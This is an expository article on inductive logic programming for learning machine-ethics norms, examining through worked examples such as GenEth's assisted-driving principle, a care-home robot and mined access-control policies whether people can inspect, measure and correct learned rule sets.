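# Inspecting and correcting machine-learned rules of conduct

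## Learned rules of conduct and the promise that people can check them

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes examples and background knowledge and returns logical rules that fit both. Since the mid-2000s, researchers in machine ethics, which tries to build machines that can choose the morally better action, have used ILP to learn norms, which are rules about what an agent must, must not or may do in given circumstances. People first judge a number of cases, for example by deciding which of two possible actions is ethically preferable. The program then generalises from these verdicts to produce an induced rule set, which is written in formal logic, whereas a neural network would store what it had learned as a large table of numbers.

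Because people can read a file of rules, the builders of these systems conclude that people can also check and correct the rules. The evidence for this is uneven, because most of the measurements concern norms that people wrote by hand or formal rules that are not norms. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) notes that designers can write an agent's ethical rules in advance, have a program learn them, or combine the two approaches.

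### How a program learns a rule from cases

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, the standard introduction to the field, describe the learner's input as three sets. Positive examples are instances where the thing to learn holds, and negative examples are instances where it does not. Background knowledge consists of the definitions and facts from which the learner builds its rules. The learner searches for a hypothesis, a set of rules H that together with the background knowledge B implies the positives and none of the negatives:

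- H ∪ B ⊨ e for every positive example e (the hypothesis is *complete*)
- H ∪ B ⊭ e for every negative example e (the hypothesis is *consistent*)

Suppose a care home wants a robot to learn when to notify a nurse about medication. Staff judge four cases. Ada and Ben refused a dose they needed on time, so the robot should notify. Carl refused too, but his dose could wait without harm, so it should not. Dora took her dose, so again it should not. The background knowledge records who refused and whose delay is harmless. A learner could return this clause, as logic programmers call a single rule:

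```
must_notify(X) :-
    refuses_dose(X),
    not harmless_delay(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and X stands for any resident. The last line is an exception, a condition that cancels a rule that would otherwise apply. The clause would cover Carl without this exception, and Dora without the line about refusal.

Here, "not" stands for negation as failure, which means the program treats a statement as false whenever it cannot prove it. The robot must therefore notify if delay is dangerous, and also if nobody has recorded anything about delay. The logic is non-monotonic, meaning that adding a fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. If a nurse enters `harmless_delay(ada)`, the duty to notify about Ada disappears even though the rule is unchanged. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, favour this kind of logic because ethical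 rules are defaults that allow exceptions.

A rule can fit all its cases and still be absurd. Suppose the records also show that Ada and Ben live on the ground floor and the other two upstairs. Then "notify if the resident lives on the ground floor" is also complete and consistent. The cost function in *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) ranks hypotheses first by how few training examples they misclassify and then by how few literals (single conditions or conclusions) they contain. It ranks the ground-floor rule above the sensible one because the ground-floor rule has two literals and the sensible one has three. A fifth case, a ground-floor resident who took her dose, would rule out the ground-floor rule.

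Real verdicts also contain mistakes. Most systems therefore settle for a hypothesis that covers as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. Even so, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* that the solutions are very sensitive to noise. The problem is worse for norms, because a learner cannot tell a misjudged case from a genuine exception.

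### Obligation, permission, exception and priority

Deontic logic is the logic of norms. An obligation is something an agent must do, and a prohibition is something it must not do, which amounts to an obligation to refrain. An action is permitted if it is not prohibited. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026), which works on human-written rules extracted from legal texts, adds the facultative, which is the opposite of the obligatory and covers what an agent may leave undone.

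The rules that ILP usually learns, such as a definition of "grandparent", can be checked against facts. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) quotes the logician David Makinson's view that norms are neither true nor false, and that people may or may not apply or respect them. Facts alone are therefore not enough to check a norm, and someone has to decide whether it is the norm people want. That decision is validation, which is separate from finding out whether a system obeys the norm.

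Priority determines which of two applicable rules prevails. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, start from the philosophical idea of a prima facie duty, which binds unless another duty overrides it. The legal system just mentioned first applies every rule whose conditions hold, then removes the decisions of rules that others supersede. Kaewsawee et al. (2026), in *PolicyKG*, translate institutions' written policies into machine-readable form and note that standard deontic logic handles conditional exceptions, such as waiver clauses, awkwardly. The established remedy is defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can defeat another. PolicyKG does not implement this logic and only records which rule overrides which.

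A conflict arises when no course of action satisfies every rule that applies. Some authors use the word more loosely. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of an obligation to do p together with a permission not to do p when some condition q holds. When q holds, the second rule permits what the first forbids, but an agent that does p breaks neither.

An ILP system provides none of this structure. In the care-home clause, "must" is only part of a name, and the learner would treat `must_notify` the same way it treats `grandparent`. Unless someone adds a constraint, it will accept both `must_notify(ada)` and `must_not_notify(ada)`. The norms that researchers have learned are also simpler than the deontic vocabulary allows. Anderson and Anderson learn a preference relation between two actions, and Dyoub and her co-authors learn when an answer counts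 as unethical, which is in effect a prohibition.

### What the builders promise

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) write in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* that ILP algorithms, in contrast to neural networks, "output rules which are easily understood by people". Their 2020 paper goes further, describing the output as "a set of rules which can be analyzed and adjusted if necessary". Anderson and Anderson (2014), whose program *GenEth* works out principles in dialogue with ethicists, instead argue that explicit principles help to justify what a system does, because the system can produce the clause that led it to choose one action over another and trace that clause back to the cases behind it.

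Researchers still make this promise. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) argue that learned logical theories "can be understood even by non-experts" and are easier to check for bias than opaque models. Their rules concern people's tastes in recipes rather than norms, but the argument is the same.

In these papers, the promise that people can check learned rules rests mostly on the form of the rules. Neither of the two papers by Dyoub and colleagues reports a test on readers, and the later one treats explainability, interpretability and comprehensibility as interchangeable. The GenEth evaluation compared the program's verdicts with those of five ethicists, which is evidence about the verdicts but does not show whether anyone could have found a fault by reading the principle. Other researchers in the field are more careful. Cropper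 and Dumančić call explainability one of the "claimed advantages" of symbolic rules and want more work on when it holds. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* that nobody has yet settled how to quantify the explainability of logical rules. They propose their own measures, such as how well the learned rules match what an agent does. Those measures deliberately involve no human readers, and the rules describe agents' learned policies, not norms.

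### Four claims that "inspectable" runs together

People who call a rule set inspectable may mean that the system can display its rules, that a reader can predict what the rules imply, that a reader can notice when a rule is wrong, or that correcting a rule has the intended effect and lasts. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

**Display** takes almost no extra work with ILP, since the output is text. But printing only the learned clauses leaves out part of what decides the robot's conduct. The care-home clause, for example, depends on what counts as a harmless delay, which is defined in the background knowledge.

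**Prediction** is easy to test by giving people a rule and a new case and asking what follows. In a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, cited by Dyoub and colleagues, participants could not work out a relational concept from the data themselves but correctly applied the definition that an ILP system had learned. This is evidence that people can use such rules, but the concept was a formal one, and participants only had to apply the definition, not judge whether it was good. Negation as failure could confuse readers of norms in particular. If a resident's record has no entry about delay, a reader might well predict that the robot waits, when in fact it notifies.

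**Noticing an error** is harder, because the reader must compare the rule with something outside it. A chatbot example that Dyoub and colleagues published in 2019 shows this difficulty with learned norms, though only on a handful of invented cases. In the first case, a customer-service bot recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight without any evidence, and the trainer marks the answer unethical. From this, the program learns the rule that every answer is unethical. This error is easy to notice, and the second case, an acceptable answer supported by evidence, narrows the rule to answers that lack supporting evidence. By the fourth case, the program has added a second clause against answers that spread a false belief.

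Neither clause covers another wrong that the same paper says the bot should learn to avoid, which is manipulating customers by stirring up feelings such as fear or sadness. In the fourth case, the trainer marks as acceptable an answer that exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, so no rule that fits this verdict can condemn an answer for exploiting emotions alone. The vocabulary has a single term for manipulation and for ordinary emotional appeal, which the paper allows, so the trainer may have had the latter in mind. Either way, a reader who sees only the two clauses has nothing to object to, because they look sensible together and the fault is an omission.

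**Lasting correction** is the most demanding of the four. Editing a clause takes seconds, but the edit may change verdicts on cases the editor never considered. It may also be lost at the next relearning, when the learner is run again after cases, background knowledge or rules have changed. If someone deletes the ground-floor rule in the care-home example and runs the same learner on the same four cases, the rule comes back, because everything that produced it is still in place. Adding the fifth case removes it. Some designs relearn often. The chatbot's learner, for example, revises its rules whenever a new case does not fit them.

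### The order of the work and who does it

To do more than display the rules, a team would have to work through them in roughly the order below. The team needs an ethicist to judge what the norms should be, a domain operator who runs the care home or customer service and knows its cases, and an engineer to run the learner.

| Step | What happens | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Count the clauses, conditions and exceptions, and the background definitions they rely on | Engineer |
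| Present | Put the rules into a form that the reviewers can read, in words the staff already use | Engineer, with the operator |
| Review | Read the rules against what people want; slip in planted errors (known mistakes) to see how many the reviewers catch | Ethicist and operator |
| Check | Search automatically for conflicts and for situations that no rule covers | Engineer |
| Correct | Decide what the norm should be, then find out whether a case, a definition or a clause is at fault | Ethicist for the norm, engineer for the source of the fault |
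| Relearn | Run the learner on the corrected material | Engineer |
| Check again | Repeat the checks and confirm that earlier corrections still hold | All three |

The literature gives ethicists most of the authority. Anderson and Anderson want principles that rest on a consensus of ethicists, and they would not let machines make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. Dyoub and colleagues accept program-generated rules as long as ethicists approve them by consensus. The operator gets less attention, although in the chatbot example the learned rules are supposed to spell out the company's own code of conduct, and someone from the company has to explain what "empathy" or "honesty" means in daily work.

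Engineers play a larger part than talk of readable rules suggests. Cropper and Dumančić report that using an ILP tool often requires a doctorate in the subject, and that sometimes only its developers know how to run it properly. Many systems need templates, called mode declarations, that specify which terms may appear in a rule. A small mistake in these can keep the system from finding a good solution. An ethicist who spots a bad rule will therefore usually depend on an engineer to change it. The engineer can edit the clause, the definition or the case, and this choice strongly affects whether the correction lasts after the next run.

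## Inspecting one learned principle line by line

Anderson and Anderson published one of GenEth's principles together with every case behind it, so a reader can check the principle by hand. It concerns assisted driving. When a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, the car's automatic control can either take over or leave the driver in charge. GenEth learned from six judged cases when one of these actions is ethically preferable to the other.

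### Duties, differentials and lower bounds

GenEth represents an action purely as a list of integers, one for each duty. Each duty is to minimise or maximise an ethically relevant feature, such as harm or respect for autonomy. The integer is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The driving example has five duties, always in this order: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people.

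Suppose a driver keeps wandering out of the lane on an empty road. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0), because it keeps the car in its lane but overrides the driver. Leaving the driver in charge scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist prefers taking control here, so GenEth subtracts the scores for leaving the driver in charge from those for taking control. It learns from the result, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), which is called the differential. It shows that taking control is two degrees better on staying in lane and two degrees worse on autonomy.

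Subtracting in the opposite order flips every sign. GenEth uses the result as a negative example, so each verdict gives the learner one comparison the principle must accept and one it must reject.

A principle is a list of alternatives, called disjuncts, joined by "or". Each disjunct sets lower bounds on some of the differentials. The bound "lane ≥ 1" holds when the first action is at least one degree better at staying in lane. A negative bound is a tolerance, so "harm ≥ −1" allows the first action to be at most one degree worse at preventing harm. If every bound in any one disjunct holds, the first action counts as preferable, however badly it does on the duties that disjunct leaves out.

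GenEth finds the bounds by starting with the loosest possible principle, which accepts every comparison, and raising the bounds until the principle rejects all the negative examples. If this also excludes a positive example, GenEth adds another disjunct to cover it. GenEth stops as soon as all the negatives are rejected, so its bounds can be lower than a reader would expect. In the first driving case, the preferred action was two degrees better on autonomy, but GenEth learned only "autonomy ≥ −1" from it because that was enough to reject the reversed comparison, which had a value of −2.

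### The six cases and the five disjuncts

The table gives the differentials with the preferred action first. The short names for the cases are added for convenience.

| Case | Situation | Preferred action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lane change | An object lies ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane | Leave the driver in charge | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
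| 2. Drifting | The driver goes in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Hospital | The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in charge | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Hay bale | A bale blocks the lane, the driver cannot change lanes and starts to brake, and a car close behind will run into a car that brakes suddenly | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
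| 5. Speeding | The driver is far over the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Pedestrian | A person is ahead, the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

From these cases GenEth produced five disjuncts, listed here in their printed order and again with names added:

- **Lane:** lane ≥ 1
- **Collision:** collision ≥ 1
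- **Harm:** harm ≥ 1
- **Speed:** speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
- **Autonomy:** lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1

Anderson and Anderson also paraphrase the principle in ordinary language. Staying in one's lane is important, they write, collisions and harm to people should be avoided, and speeding should be prevented unless it may be an attempt to save a life. This paraphrase is milder than the formal text. It calls staying in lane important, but under the lane disjunct, an action that is one degree better on that duty is preferable no matter what else it does. The paraphrase also leaves out the autonomy disjunct.

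A reader can check the principle against its cases in a few minutes. The autonomy disjunct covers the lane-change case because no differential in that case is below −1. The lane disjunct covers drifting, the speed disjunct covers speeding, and the harm disjunct covers the hospital and pedestrian cases. The hay-bale case satisfies both the collision and harm disjuncts. The principle is therefore consistent with all six verdicts.

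The principle must also reject all six reversals. In the reversed cases, the differentials for lane, collision and harm never rise above 0, so the three disjuncts with a single bound all fail. The speed differential is positive only in the reversed hospital case, where harm is −2 and does not meet the speed disjunct's second bound. The autonomy disjunct always fails because each reversal has a value of −2 or lower for at least one of the four duties the disjunct mentions. The principle is therefore complete and consistent, as Anderson and Anderson claim.

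The paper matches the lane-change case to disjunct 4 and the speeding case to disjunct 5, but in the printed principle disjunct 4 covers speeding and disjunct 5 covers the lane change. This error doesn't affect any verdict, but it would mislead anyone tracing a clause back to its cases. The collision disjunct covers only the hay bale case, which the harm disjunct also covers, so the principle would still fit all six verdicts without it.

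### A person in the lane

This case is the same as the pedestrian case except that the adjacent lane is clear. A person is in the car's lane and the driver is not reacting. If the automatic control takes over, it can swerve into the empty lane. Otherwise, the car stays in its lane and hits the person. This case and the scores and calculations that follow are not from Anderson and Anderson.

On the scale used in the published cases, keeping the lane might score (−1, 1, 1, 0, −2) and swerving (1, −1, −1, 0, 2). Keeping the lane minus swerving is (−2, 2, 2, 0, −4). The lane differential is 2, so the lane disjunct holds and keeping the lane is preferable. Swerving minus keeping the lane is (2, −2, −2, 0, 4), which satisfies both the collision and harm disjuncts, so swerving is also preferable.

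This result does not depend on the exact scores. Anderson and Anderson's paraphrase describes collisions as damage to vehicles, and in the pedestrian case both actions score 0 on that duty. If we keep that case's scores and add only the difference in lane keeping, the differential is (0, 2, 2, 0, −2). The lane disjunct still favours hitting the person, while the harm disjunct favours swerving.

The 2014 paper defines the relation as "ethically preferable". Under that definition, the clash is a contradiction, because each action would be better than the other. In an earlier version, from 2013, Anderson and Anderson also treat pairs of equally good actions as negative examples, and raise a bound from −1 to 1 to exclude them.

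If the relation means "preferable or equal", the principle declares a tie. This reading has more support. The 2014 paper describes a principle as sorting actions into groups of equal preference, and says that GenEth begins with a principle under which all actions are equally preferable. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, define the relation as "preferable (or equal)". They write that when clauses hold in both directions, there is no ethical justification for choosing one action over the other. The driving principle also fits this reading better. Comparing an action with itself gives a differential of 0 on every duty, which satisfies the autonomy disjunct, so if the relation meant strict preference, every action would be better than itself.

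Neither reading gives the right verdict. A contradiction gives the car no guidance, and a tie ranks running the person over as equal to swerving. The outcome could then depend on software details that have nothing to do with ethics. If the program checks only whether one of the actions, keeping the lane or swerving, is preferable, it will get a yes for whichever one it checks.

Under the tie reading, the driving principle as printed is also not transitive, although Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive relation. In a transitive relation, if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Suppose three actions score 1, 0 and −1 on staying in lane and are otherwise identical. The first ties with the second, and the second with the third, because the autonomy disjunct allows a difference of one degree. But the first beats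 the third, because the disjunct does not allow a difference of two. Such actions cannot be sorted into groups of equal preference. This causes no problem when the car has only two options, but it could matter for a robot that ranks many.

### Why the fault is there, and whether a reader would see it

The lane disjunct is unqualified because the learner raises a bound only to exclude a negative example, and in these six cases staying in lane never conflicts with anything except the driver's autonomy. The speed disjunct includes a safeguard, "harm ≥ −1", because of the hospital case. The ethicist judged that the speeding driver in that case should be left alone for the passenger's sake, and "speed ≥ 1" by itself would have covered the reverse of that verdict.

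The learner might have learned something similar from the lane-change case, where the driver is right to leave the lane. But both actions score −1 on staying in lane, so the difference is 0 and the learner can't learn anything about that duty from the case. A reader who sees only the principle cannot tell that the safeguard is missing because of how someone scored this case.

Anderson and Anderson say that the principle comes from relatively few cases, that it does not cover everything one might expect of an assisted-driving system, and that more cases would probably refine it. They also call its judgments on untested cases provisional. If an ethicist entered the person in the lane as a seventh case, the learner would have to find a principle that rejects the wrong verdict. The example is therefore weak evidence against GenEth's method of learning. It bears more directly on whether someone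 reading the principle would notice that the seventh case is needed.

A careful reader has a fair chance of finding the fault in a principle this short, because comparing the lane disjunct with the speed disjunct raises the obvious question of why harm limits one and not the other. GenEth's interface helps somewhat by translating the principle into natural language and drawing a graph that links each case to its features, its duties and the disjunct it satisfies. However, it puts each disjunct on a separate tab. This suits someone reading one condition at a time, but the fault here appears only when the reader compares two disjuncts.

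GenEth does check for contradictions between cases, and flags any two that have the same scores but opposite verdicts. The 2013 version shows that this can be useful, with the example of a robot that reminds patients to take their medication. The ethicist had judged that the robot should not notify anyone when a patient declines a dose that offers only a small benefit. A later case had identical scores, but the patient did not respond at all, and the ethicist wanted the robot to notify someone. GenEth reported the contradiction, and the ethicist resolved it by adding a new feature, interaction with the patient. This check would not flag the lane disjunct, because the six driving cases do not contradict one another.

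The program can also prompt for cases that involve duties, or combinations of duties, not yet in the principle. That might lead an ethicist to think of the person in the lane, but it might not, because lane keeping and harm already appear together in the autonomy disjunct.

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, reviewed GenEth alongside other systems for ethical reasoning. They accept that GenEth can explain its decisions, but point out that errors can arise when programmers implement rules like these and when people try to express their values in them. The lane disjunct is an error in expressing values, and an explanation would not expose it, because a car that kept its lane could accurately report that it had chosen the action two degrees better at staying in lane.

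Liao and colleagues are more cautious than Dennis and Fisher about explanation, at least for the eldercare robot that Anderson and Anderson later built around a GenEth principle. They write that this version "cannot provide explanations about why an action is taken". The robot gets the scores for each action from a decision tree outside the principle, which a program derived from examples supplied by the project's ethicist.

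### Testing the disjuncts against each other

Nobody has to think of a pedestrian to find out that two disjuncts can clash. Call their lower bounds on some duty *u* and *v*, and let *w* be the differential between the first action and the second. The first disjunct favours the first action if *w* ≥ *u* on every duty. The second disjunct favours the second action if −*w* ≥ *v* on every duty. Both hold together if

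*u* ≤ *w* ≤ −*v*

for every duty. Some value of *w* satisfies this exactly when *u* + *v* ≤ 0. So two disjuncts can hold in opposite directions if, for every duty, their lower bounds add up to zero or less.

If a disjunct omits a duty, the bound for that duty is the lowest possible differential. In the driving example, scores for collision, speed and harm run from −2 to 2, so their differentials can fall to −4. Scores for lane and autonomy run from −1 to 1, so their differentials can fall to −2. The full lane disjunct is therefore (−4, 1, −2, −4, −4), and the full harm disjunct is (−4, −2, −2, −4, 1). Their sum is (−8, −1, −4, −8, −3). No entry is above zero, so the two disjuncts can clash.

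The same sums for all ten pairs are as follows.

| Pair of disjuncts | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane and collision | −3 | −1 | −4 | −8 | −8 |
| Lane and harm | −8 | −1 | −4 | −8 | −3 |
| Lane and speed | −8 | −1 | −4 | −3 | −5 |
| Lane and autonomy | −8 | 0 | −3 | −5 | −5 |
| Collision and harm | −3 | −4 | −4 | −8 | −3 |
| Collision and speed | −3 | −4 | −4 | −3 | −5 |
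| Collision and autonomy | −3 | −3 | −3 | −5 | −5 |
| Harm and speed | −8 | −4 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| Harm and autonomy | −8 | −3 | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| Speed and autonomy | −8 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −2 |

All ten pairs can clash. The autonomy disjunct can also clash with itself, which is how it produces ties between actions that differ by a degree or less.

The collision and autonomy disjuncts can conflict even when lanes are not involved. Suppose the car is about to hit an empty parked vehicle, nobody would be hurt, and the automatic control could brake safely. Leaving the driver in charge might score (−2, 0, 1, 0, 0) and taking control (1, 0, −1, 0, 0), for a differential of (−3, 0, 2, 0, 0). The autonomy disjunct has no bound on collision, so it holds and favours letting the crash happen. The collision disjunct favours braking, so the principle again does not determine which action is better.

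Such clashes occur in most of the combinations of differentials that the principle covers. Three of the duties have nine possible differentials each and the other two have five, which gives 18,225 combinations. The principle holds in both directions for 12,995 of them (71%) and in exactly one direction for the other 5,230. Many of these combinations would never arise on a road, so the 71% is not an estimate of how often a car would be stuck, but it does show that six cases leave most combinations unresolved.

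Other GenEth principles give different results. The medication principle in the 2013 version has four disjuncts, and all six pairs of them can clash. The eldercare principle that Liao and colleagues print has ten disjuncts over seven duties, and only two of the 45 pairs can clash. Most of its disjuncts require an action to be no worse on several duties, so there are much fewer ways for another disjunct to favour the opposite choice.

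One of those two pairs deserves an ethicist's attention because it allows a tie between two actions when one is a single degree better at preventing a patient's prolonged immobility but four degrees worse at avoiding harm to that patient. The other pair may be what the ethicist wanted. It allows a tie when one action does slightly more good and the other is three degrees better at keeping the robot ready for use, with everything else equal.

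The pairwise test can miss a flaw, as the eldercare principle also shows. The principle's first disjunct says that an action is preferable if it is at least two degrees better at preventing immobility, provided that it is at most one degree worse at honouring commitments and at most two degrees worse at doing good. It sets no limit on harm. An action that is four degrees worse on harm can therefore be preferred, and no other disjunct favours the alternative. The test finds no clash because the principle gives a single, definite answer, even though many people would reject it. Whether the robot could ever face such a choice depends on the scores that its decision tree assigns, but only someone who reads the disjunct and looks for what is missing would raise that question.

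### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson call their comparison of GenEth's verdicts with those of ethicists an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to compare a machine's answers with a person's. GenEth does well if it picks the same action as the ethicist.

Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, whether to press a patient to reconsider a treatment decision, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The system had learned a separate principle for each of these four domains. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. The 17 disagreements were spread over 11 questions, and on each of these most of the ethicists still agreed with the system. Disagreement was most common in the treatment-decision domain, where Anderson and Anderson think people would be less likely to use such a system anyway.

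Measurements of learned norms like these are scarce, but the 88% agreement rate looks better than it is, partly because one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person, the rate is 95 of 112, or 85%, and the four outside ethicists' individual rates range from 75% to 89%.

The choice of questions matters more, because about 60% of them were cases from which GenEth had learned. A complete and consistent principle necessarily reproduces the verdicts on its training cases, so those questions test only whether other ethicists share those verdicts. This is useful to know because the method relies on consensus, but it does not show how well the principle extends to new situations. Anderson and Anderson do not report agreement on the new questions separately.

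There were only two new questions for assisted driving. In one, the driver has a hay bale ahead and starts to brake. In the other, the driver is slightly over the speed limit. If slight speeding gets the same scores for speed and autonomy as speeding does in the hospital case, and nothing else is at stake, the differential for taking control is (0, 0, −2, 2, 0). The speed disjunct then holds and no disjunct favours leaving the driver alone, so the car takes control even though the driver is only slightly over the limit. With milder scores, the result could be a tie. The system's decision here may therefore depend as much on the scoring as on the principle.

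None of the eight driving questions involves a conflict between staying in lane and a person's safety. The pedestrian case comes closest, but it specifies that the driver cannot change lanes. Even if all five ethicists had agreed with every driving verdict, the lane disjunct would still have been wrong.

Anderson and Anderson expect that they could raise agreement by rewording the questions to make the relevant ethical features clearer. That might remove real misunderstandings, but it would also steer the ethicists towards the features that GenEth already uses and make them less likely to notice a missing one.

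These results come from the 2014 paper. Anderson and Anderson published a longer journal article under the same title in 2018. In the 2014 test, nobody asked the ethicists to read the five disjuncts and say whether they would want a car to follow them.

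## Measuring how long a learned rule set has become

An ethicist could read all five disjuncts of the driving principle in a minute or two, but other induced rule sets contain more than a thousand rules. Before asking people to review a rule set, an engineer should find out how much they would have to read. The number of clauses is a poor measure of that.

### What to count

Counting clauses gives a clause with one condition the same weight as a clause with ten. Counting conditions corrects this, but some conditions are harder to read than others. An exception makes the reader work out what it cancels, and an exception to an exception is harder still. The number of distinct predicates (names such as `refuses_dose`) shows how many terms a reader must learn, but not which of them stand for facts that staff record and which depend on definitions in the background knowledge.

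Here are two invented rule sets for the care-home robot. The first is flat:

```
must_notify(X) :- refuses_dose(X), urgent_dose(X).
must_notify(X) :- unresponsive(X).
must_notify(X) :- fallen(X), alone(X).
```

The second is nested, and two of its terms need background definitions, which follow the three learned clauses:

```
must_notify(X) :- refuses_dose(X), not excused(X).
excused(X)     :- harmless_delay(X), not overruled(X).
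overruled(X)   :- repeated_refusal(X).

harmless_delay(X)   :- due(X,D), low_risk(D), hours_late(X,H), H < 4.
repeated_refusal(X) :- refusals_today(X,N), N >= 3.
```

| Count | Flat set | Nested set |
|---|---|---|
| Learned clauses | 3 | 3 |
| Conditions in them | 5 | 5 |
| Distinct predicates in them | 6 | 6 |
| Levels of exception | 0 | 2 |
| Clauses, with background definitions | 3 | 5 |
| Conditions, with background definitions | 5 | 11 |
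| Predicates, with background definitions | 6 | 10 |

Suppose Ada refuses an urgent dose. The first clause of the flat set decides the case, and the reader can ignore the other two. Now suppose the home uses the nested set, and Ada refuses, for the third time that day, a low-risk drug that is one hour late. The first clause requires the robot to notify a nurse unless Ada is excused. The second excuses her because the delay is harmless, unless something overrules the excuse. The third overrules it because she has refused repeatedly. The reader needs all five clauses to work out that the robot must notify a nurse.

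Even the fuller counts leave out the numbers inside conditions. If someone changes the limit for a harmless delay from four hours to twelve, the robot behaves differently but every count stays the same. GenEth's driving principle changed in this way as it grew. After four cases, its autonomy disjunct allowed an action to be up to three degrees worse at preventing harm; after six, it allowed only one degree worse.

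### Published norms are short

MedEthEx, which Anderson and Anderson built with Chris Armen in 2005, gives advice on dilemmas in medical ethics and uses ILP to learn when one action supersedes another. Its builders trained it on four cases from a type of dilemma with only 18 possible combinations of duties. An ethicist could check such a system by going through every verdict, without reading its rules. That is not possible for the driving principle, which has 18,225 combinations.

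Dyoub and colleagues say that MedEthEx gives each duty a weight and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum. A list of weights would be very short, with one number per duty. But Anderson and Anderson say they proved in 2006 that linear weights cannot capture how duties interact, which they give as one reason for using ILP.

They also print the driving principle at several stages of training, so its growth is easy to follow. The last column of this table is calculated from the ranges they give for each duty.

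| After case | Disjuncts | Conditions | Duties | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 125 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 125 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3,125 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10,125 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 18,225 |

The third case added two new duties but no disjunct, because the existing principle already gave the right verdict. The principle still ended with five disjuncts for six cases. A list of the verdicts would have been only one line longer, but it would have covered no new situations.

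The chatbot rules that Dyoub and colleagues learned are shorter still. After five cases they consist of two clauses, each with two conditions, one of which only requires that the item be an answer. The eldercare principle discussed earlier is the longest, at ten disjuncts. All of these norms were learned, but they come from demonstrations, so they are little evidence of how long a rule set for everyday work would be.

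### Permissions mined from access records

Access control offers larger examples. In attribute-based access control, rules grant permissions according to attributes of the user and the resource, such as a person's department or a file's type. Many organisations have only a long table of who may open what, or a log of who opened what. Policy-mining algorithms generalise rules from these records. The rules are norms because they state what people may do, but the records are not judged cases. Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, point out that the permissions people use can drift far from what managers intended. An algorithm that learns from a log will also learn any such drift it contains.

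Xu and Stoller (2013), in *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies*, presented what they believe was the first algorithm of this kind. They measure length by weighted structural complexity (WSC), which adds up the elements in each rule:

WSC(rule) = w₁ × (values in the user conditions) + w₂ × (values in the resource conditions) + w₃ × (operations) + w₄ × (constraints linking user and resource)

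The WSC of a rule set is the sum of the WSCs of its rules. The user of the algorithm chooses the weights, and Xu and Stoller set them all to 1 in their 2013 experiments. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (Xu and Stoller, 2014) gives the example of a rule that lets people add and read scores in the gradebook of any course they teach. The rule has no user conditions, one resource condition (the resource is a gradebook), two operations and one constraint (the course is among those they teach), so its WSC is 4 with every weight set to 1.

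WSC is a better measure than the number of rules, but it leaves out a lot. Xu and Stoller's rule language has no negation and therefore no exceptions, so their measure has no term for nesting. It also doesn't count what a reader must know about the attributes. A count of this kind would give the two care-home sets the same score.

To test their algorithm, Xu and Stoller wrote sample policies by hand, expanded each into a table of permissions and mined rules from the table. Their university policy has ten rules. It grants 168 permissions with a small hand-written dataset and about 24,000 with generated data for 20 departments. The algorithm returned ten rules both times, so more cases of the same kind need not make a rule set longer.

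*An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) compares a new algorithm with earlier ones, including Cotrini and colleagues' Rhapsody. Some of its logs are synthetic, and two contain real data from Amazon. The table below lists its results alongside the other published sizes.

| Rule set | Cases or records | Origin of the rules | Rules | Conditions or WSC |
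|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted driving (Anderson and Anderson) | 6 judged cases | Learned norms | 5 | 9 conditions |
| Customer-service chatbot (Dyoub and colleagues) | 5 judged cases | Learned norms | 2 | 4 conditions |
| University, health-care and project-management policies (Xu and Stoller) | 51 to about 24,000 permissions | Hand-written permissions, learned back from a table | 10, 9 and 11 | – |
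| Synthetic organisation (Kumar and colleagues) | 2,000 log entries | Permissions learned from a synthetic log | 10 | – |
| University policy (*An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs*) | 2.7 million requests | Hand-written permissions, learned back from a synthetic log | 20 (original: 10) | WSC 91 (original: 33) |
| Amazon, UCI dataset (same paper) | 70,000 requests | Permissions learned from a real log | 24 with the new algorithm, 466 with Rhapsody | WSC 92 and 1,247 |
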